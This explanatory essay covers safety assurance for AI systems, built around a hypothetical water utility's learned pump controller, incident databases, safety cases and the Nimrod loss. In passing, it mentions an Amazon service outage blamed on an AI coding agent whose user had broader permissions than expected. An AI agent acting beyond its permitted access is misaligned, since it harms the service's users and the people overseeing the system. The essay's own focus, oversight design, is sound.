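Public collections such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor rely largely on news reports, so they are much more likely to include events that involve a famous company, a visible harm or a new technology. The Cost Explorer outage affected one service in one region and, according to Amazon, prompted no customer enquiries. It became widely known because employees spoke to a newspaper, and GeekWire notes that numerous outlets then repeated the story as an example of the risks of AI agents. A 13-hour controller failure at a water utility might get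 one paragraph in a local paper, with no mention of software.

Incident lists omit some failures because nobody recognises them, as when staff log a bad pump command as a burst main. Lists can also include incidents that don't belong. If Amazon's account of the outage is right, a database that lists it as a failure caused by AI is wrong.

Mandatory reports contain errors as well. NHTSA warns that companies have misclassified some driver-assistance systems as fully automated driving, and vice versa. A rise in a database's yearly total could come from more failures, more systems in use, more press interest or a change in classification. These databases are still useful for finding out what can go wrong. For each incident, a utility could check whether its own controller could fail in the same way.

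### Estimating how many incidents are missing

Two incomplete lists can give a rough idea of how many incidents both have missed. Suppose one list has 30 incidents, another has 20, and 10 appear on both (invented figures). The first list contains 10 of the 20 incidents on the second, or half. If it also contains half of all incidents, there are

30 × 20 / 10 = 60

in total. The lists name 40 different incidents between them, so about 20 are missing from both. Biologists use the same method to estimate animal populations by catching, marking and recapturing. With such small numbers, chance alone gives a 95% interval of roughly 40 to 77.

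The estimate assumes that the lists are independent, so that being on one makes an incident no more likely to be on the other. Press coverage makes this doubtful, because a well-publicised incident tends to reach both. Suppose that 20 incidents attracted press coverage and 70 did not:

| | On the first list | On the second list | On both | Actual number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With press coverage | 16 | 10 | 8 | 20 |
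| Without press coverage | 14 | 10 | 2 | 70 |
| Total | 30 | 20 | 10 | 90 |

The lists have the same lengths and the same overlap as before, so the formula still gives 60, but the real total is 90. Applying the formula separately to each group gives 16 × 10 / 8 = 20 and 14 × 10 / 2 = 70, which add up to the correct total. This works only if the lists are independent within each group, and the second group's estimate depends on just two shared incidents. If coverage is the main link between the lists, 60 is probably a minimum.

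Other errors can make the estimate too high. If the lists describe two of the 10 shared incidents so differently that nobody matches them, the overlap falls to eight and the estimate rises to 75. The dispute over whether AWS had one outage or two shows how easily this could happen. Lists from sources that rarely cover the same events, such as newspapers and confidential staff reports, also overlap less than independent lists would, which raises the estimate too.

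The hypothetical utility could compare its log of blocked commands and pressure alarms with customer complaints. These sources are more independent of each other than two lists compiled from press reports, although a severe pressure loss is likely to appear in both. A brief drop in pressure at night would appear in neither if the district had no gauge and nobody was using the taps.

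## Assembling the evidence and deciding what the system may do

The hypothetical utility now has test results, trip records, incident reports and supplier documents, but none of them determines what the controller should be allowed to do. Someone has to use this evidence to argue for a conclusion about next year's risk, in enough detail that someone else can find any weak step. Engineers call such an argument an assurance case, or a safety case when it concerns safety. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a safety case as a documented, structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given context.

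### How an assurance case works

An assurance case starts with a top claim, which is a true-or-false statement about a named system. It divides that claim into smaller ones, with evidence for each and an explanation of why the evidence supports it. The explanation is the easiest part to leave out. For example, 3,000 tests of a pressure trip without a failure support the claim that the trip fails at most once in 1,000 demands only if the tests resemble real demands, so the case has to include the reasons for thinking they do.

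A defeater is a fact that would overturn a claim or undermine the evidence for it. If the trip failed ten of its next 1,000 tests, the claim would probably be false. If a technician found that the tests had bypassed the real pressure sensor, the claim might still be true, but the 3,000 tests would no longer support it. Authors easily overlook the second kind because nothing has visibly gone wrong.

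Dong and colleagues build cases for learned components from the top down. They set a safety target for the whole system, search systematically for hazards, trace each one's causes and then give every component its own target. They suggest deciding how much risk is acceptable by comparison with human performance or with a system that doesn't use machine learning, though they concede there are no definitive answers yet. The utility has already taken a similar step by dividing Claim B between the controller and the trips.

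### The case for the water utility

Suppose that after the stuck-sensor incident, engineers add a check for readings that never change and issue release 15. It completes 62 days of shadow operation without an unsafe command. It then runs two stations for 90 days, followed by five, ten and all 20 stations for 36 days each, again without an unsafe command. This adds up to 34,560 station-hours of live control in 198 days. (All figures in this case are invented.)

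The utility's top claim is that, for the next twelve months, release 15 can run the pumps at all 20 stations within its safety limits and with no more risk to customers than the old pump timers posed.

| Claim | Evidence | Rests on | Defeaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| The controller issues at most 1 unsafe command per 10,000 station-hours | None in 34,560 station-hours of live control | Measurement | The log missed some, or somebody changed the model, code or settings |
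| Next year's conditions will resemble those on record | Five storms, two heatwaves and no hard frost in 260 days of shadow and live operation | Assumption | A hard frost, a stronger storm or a new main |
| A pressure trip fails at most once in 1,000 demands | No failures in 3,000 tests of the whole chain | Measurement | Regular tests stop, or many standby pumps start at once on a weak supply |
| Whatever causes an unsafe command rarely disables the trip too | Separate sensors, wiring, power and technicians, plus trials with false readings | Analysis | Anything the two turn out to share |
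| One error won't quickly stop the pumps everywhere | A safety limit blocks the controller from stopping pumps at more than five stations within an hour | Analysis | An error that spreads slowly |
| Training left no dangerous habits | Supplier's records, and checks of the worst station and the night shift's late starts | Analysis | A habit that nobody thought to test for |
| The old timers can take over in time | 30 handover drills without a failure | Measurement | Timers out of repair, or a burst too large for the pumps |
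| Staff will notice if the controller gets worse | Weekly counts of crossings of the warning line | Assumption | Unsafe commands increase but crossings don't |

The live record is long enough for Claim A's bound, but it doesn't cover all seasons, as the claim does. Five storms without a failure are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a controller that fails in up to 45% of storms. Lowering that limit to 10% would take 29 storms without a failure, or about four years at the recent rate. There is no evidence about hard frost. The utility can therefore support Claim A only for ordinary weather and heat.

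Claim B remains unproven, because only the engineers' analysis supports the assumption that the controller and the trips fail independently.

### What the utility should allow

The utility doesn't have to keep the timers until it can prove Claim B for the controller, since nobody has proven it for the timers either. At their rate of three unsafe commands per 10,000 station-hours, the timers would have issued about ten during the controller's live operation. The same trips back up both systems. The controller's main disadvantage is that one error can affect many stations, so the decision depends heavily on the limit that slows such an error.

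The utility could reasonably allow automatic control at all 20 stations in ordinary weather and heat. When forecasters expect a storm or hard frost, the timers take over, because the utility has years of experience with them in such weather. The controller keeps running in shadow mode, so staff can compare its commands with those of the timers. One objection to this switch is that better control might help customers most in a storm, and the comparison is a safe way to find out.

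The utility should write down what would change this decision before it starts.

| Trigger | What happens |
|---|---|
| In ten more storms, the controller's shadow commands include no more unsafe ones than the timers issued | Expand: the controller runs two stations in storms, with an operator on duty |
| One unsafe command | Shrink: that station returns to its timer until engineers find the cause |
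| A trip fails a test | Shrink: an operator supervises that station until the trip works again |
| Somebody changes the model, code or settings | Shrink: the timers take over and the new release starts in replay |
| Unsafe commands at three stations within an hour, or seven in 62 days across the utility | Stop: all stations return to their timers |
| A dangerous pressure loss with the controller's commands among the causes | Stop, and an independent reviewer re-examines the whole case |

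A station doesn't return to timer control when its trip fails, because the timer would be just as unprotected and issues more unsafe commands than the learned controller. The expansion rule allows only a small step because ten storms are still weak evidence about rare failures.

Withdrawing the system's authority should be easier than restoring it. The operator on duty should be able to return any station to its timer without asking a manager responsible for the energy savings. Only someone outside the project should be able to reverse a stop.

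### An agent that can investigate but not repair

Software can also be useful with much less authority. Somarouthu (2026), in *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents*, describes an agent that diagnoses faults in the service behind Kiro, the Amazon coding tool at the centre of the Cost Explorer dispute. When an alarm opens a ticket, the agent searches logs, tests possible explanations and posts a diagnosis with links to the queries it used. In one case, early on a Sunday morning, this took 13 minutes and 35 seconds. The agent handles about 250 investigations a month.

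The agent's access to AWS accounts is read-only, and 96.9% of its tool calls only read data. Only people can resolve a ticket or change its severity, and people must review the fixes the agent drafts. These restrictions apply to the agent's own credentials, so they don't depend on its judgement. In the Cost Explorer outage, by contrast, the engineer using Kiro had broader permissions than expected.

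This is a vendor's report on its own product, and the two investigations it describes in most detail were both successes. A buyer would want an outsider to check a sample of the diagnoses and count the wrong ones. Somarouthu admits some failures. For example, the team's software stores engineers' corrections and adds them to every later session, but the part that captures them once accepted whatever text was pending, so one bad correction could mislead many investigations. The stored corrections also change the agent's behaviour from week to week, which makes it hard to claim reliability for a fixed version.

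Read-only access prevents the agent from deleting anything, but a wrong diagnosis can still lead a person to delete something. Automation bias is likely because the on-call engineer now reviews a finished explanation at 2:46 instead of starting an investigation at 2:33. A water utility using such an agent for pump alarms could test for this bias with planted faults, as it would for wrong pump suggestions.

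Authority can also differ between actions. AWS advises customers to sort an agent's actions into those it may take alone, those it must report and those that need approval. If no reviewer is available, the system should fall back to a safe default. Google's *AI in SRE* adds that an action's risk depends on current conditions, such as other incidents in progress and the time of day. The utility might let the system start an extra pump without approval but require approval to stop the last pump feeding a low reservoir. The utility would have to choose the safe default carefully, because doing nothing can leave a district without water.

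### What official texts require

The guidance closest to the utility's situation is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). CISA, the American agency for infrastructure security, wrote this voluntary guidance with Australia's cyber security centre and seven other agencies. It advises owners to test AI away from live equipment first, limit how far AI can actively control equipment without a human in the loop, and set thresholds for returning to non-AI control. It also warns that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial systems.

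The guidance sets no failure rate. Its worked example, an invented plan to predict generator faults, has targets of 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs, but it requires only that fault detection be "reliable" and that false alarms be "rare". An owner who copied the example would therefore have no numerical limit on missed faults.

The advice about a human in the loop needs some interpretation, because requiring operators to approve every command at the 20 stations would give them 5,760 decisions a day. CISA also warns that problems can escalate before operators notice them, and suggests safety thresholds and alternative sensors as points for intervention. Under the utility's plan, limits act automatically and people decide when to withdraw the controller. This seems consistent with CISA's guidance, but the utility should record its reasons.

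Two standards for vehicles give more detail on the argument. UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), usually called UL 4600, covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. According to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Vehicle Technology*, it provides for claims, argument and evidence throughout a product's life, with a self-assessment and an independent assessment. However, Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* reported that the first edition allowed the independent assessor to be an employee of the company. UL says the standard sets no pass mark or acceptable level of risk.

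ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, covers AI in mass-produced road vehicles. Its guidance on safety requirements, data quality, design, testing and evidence helps manufacturers support a claim that there is no "unreasonable risk". A water utility could borrow its structure, although the document doesn't cover pumps. Salako and Muhammad explain that it extends ISO 26262, the general standard for safety-related car electronics, which requires more rigorous and more independent checks where a hazard is greater. ISO has listed ISO/PAS 8800 for revision since February 2026.

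The EU's AI Act will eventually require providers of high-risk systems, including those used as safety components in water and power supply, to manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep logs, enable human oversight and declare how accurate the system is. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy without giving a figure. For infrastructure, Article 43 lets providers assess their own compliance without an outside body.

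The postponed start date for infrastructure is 2 December 2027. Leaseurope, a trade association for the leasing industry, gives the later date of 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products. The European Union attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national oversight. Its explanation of the narrower definition of a safety component emphasises the provider's stated purpose, so a supplier might still argue that its pump controller falls outside the definition. The utility should make its case however the supplier classifies the controller.

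| Text | Required failure rate | Process | Independent review |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA's principles (voluntary) | None; owners set their own thresholds | Testing, monitoring, human oversight and fallback | Regular audits, but the vendor may carry out the security audits |
| UL 4600 | None | A safety case for the product's whole life | Yes, though the assessor could be an employee under the first edition |
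| ISO/PAS 8800 | None in its published summary | Safety requirements, data, design, testing and evidence | Depends on the hazard rating under ISO 26262 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | None; providers declare accuracy | Risk management, data quality, logs and human oversight | None from outside for infrastructure |

A utility could follow all four and still not know how often its controller can acceptably fail. IEC 61508 does set numerical levels for safety functions, so the utility can take its target from that standard or derive one from the harm its customers would tolerate.

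### The Nimrod safety case

Critics of assurance cases argue that authors often decide that a system is safe and then collect support for that conclusion. Their best-known example is the Nimrod XV230, a British military reconnaissance aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006 after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe. It exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case. *Normalisation of Deviance*, in the London Review of Books, reports that the safety case took nearly four years to produce and cost more than £400,000.

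Haddon-Cave (2017), who led the official inquiry into the loss of a Nimrod aircraft, describes its findings in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*. The Ministry of Defence had outsourced the Nimrod's safety case to the aircraft's manufacturers. No one who flew or maintained the Nimrod had helped to write it, and few of them knew it existed. About 40% of the risks were still open or poorly controlled when officials signed it off, including the one that caused the loss. The safety case did not address the lack of fire suppression in a bay where fuel could reach pipes at 400 degrees.

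The inquiry's report, quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, blames a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That is the same argument as "it has never failed", but the fleet had leaked fuel in the 1970s and 1980s, and people had come to accept the leaks as normal. The report concludes that a competent safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the loss.

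The problem extended beyond one aircraft. Haddon-Cave cites Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, where witnesses described auditors who followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. He also warns that large diagrams of claims and evidence can seem convincing just because they are complicated. Neither inquiry compared systems with and without safety cases, so we can't tell from them how often such cases mislead people or whether another method would work better. Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable, but he recommended renaming them "Risk Cases" so that the people writing them would stop assuming the system was safe. The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations but rejected that one, according to the UK Military Aviation Authority's *5 Years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014).

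The water utility could easily repeat the mistake. By the time the utility presents its case, the controller is already running all 20 stations and saving electricity, so the utility's managers have a strong reason to want approval.

### Can a case be made harder to bias?

Independent challenge is the most direct remedy. Lee and colleagues propose that a government body or accredited third party check each case, including whether the evidence is authentic and whether controls still work. This is compatible with Haddon-Cave's recommendation to bring safety cases in-house, which concerned who writes them. Operators should help write the case because they know how the equipment behaves in practice, and outsiders should look for flaws in it. The outsiders need the raw logs and enough time to run their own tests, or they will end up auditing paperwork, as the rail auditors did.

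Another remedy is to require authors to list defeaters. Salako and Muhammad describe Assurance 2.0, which makes defeaters an explicit part of the argument, so that authors have to answer each one with evidence or leave it visibly open. Haddon-Cave endorses a related suggestion by two safety engineers, McDermid and Kelly, that authors should argue "the risks are controlled" instead of "the system is safe". Authors can still list only the defeaters they know how to answer, so the utility could ask its night shift, its maintenance staff and a rival supplier for their own lists, and have the reviewer add anything the authors left out.

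Continuous updating counters the tendency to file a case away after approval. Lee and colleagues point out that an outside supplier may change a model without telling the system's owner, so updating matters more for AI than for most equipment. At the utility, a missed trip test or a new software version should automatically reopen the claims that depend on it. But automatic updates check only the conditions someone built into them. A dashboard could stay green after a contractor connected a trip and the controller to the same power supply, so people still need to inspect the equipment.

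These remedies make it harder to hide a weak argument, but they work only if the reviewer can refuse approval.

### Questions for the reviewer

Some gaps, like the missing frost, justify a narrower approval. The answers in the right-hand column below should stop approval altogether, because with them the reviewer cannot tell whether even a narrow claim is true or whether anyone could withdraw the controller in time.

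| Question | Answer that should stop approval |
|---|---|
| Exactly what may the software do, and in which conditions? | Its actual permissions are unknown or broader than the case assumes |
| Which version does the evidence cover, and who can change it? | The supplier can change the model without notice |
| Who counted the failures, and how would they have recognised one? | The controller's own log is the only record |
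| Which conditions are missing from the record, and what happens when they occur? | The controller stays in charge because nobody has a plan for them |
| What do the controller and its safety limits share? | They share a sensor or power supply, or nobody has checked |
| When did the fallback last run the equipment? | Not since the controller took over |
| Which operators helped to write the case? | None, or they haven't seen it |
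| Who tried to prove the case wrong, and what changed as a result? | Nobody outside the project tried |
| Which claims rest on assumption, and who accepted the risk? | The authors present every claim as proven |
| What event would make you switch the controller off, and who can do it tonight? | Nobody can name the event or the person |

If the reviewer refuses, the controller can go back to shadow operation, where it will keep producing evidence while the timers run the pumps. In the meantime, the utility loses the energy savings, and if the controller was safer, customers remain exposed to the timers' higher rate of unsafe commands. The reviewer should weigh these consequences too, and tell the utility exactly what evidence would change the decision.
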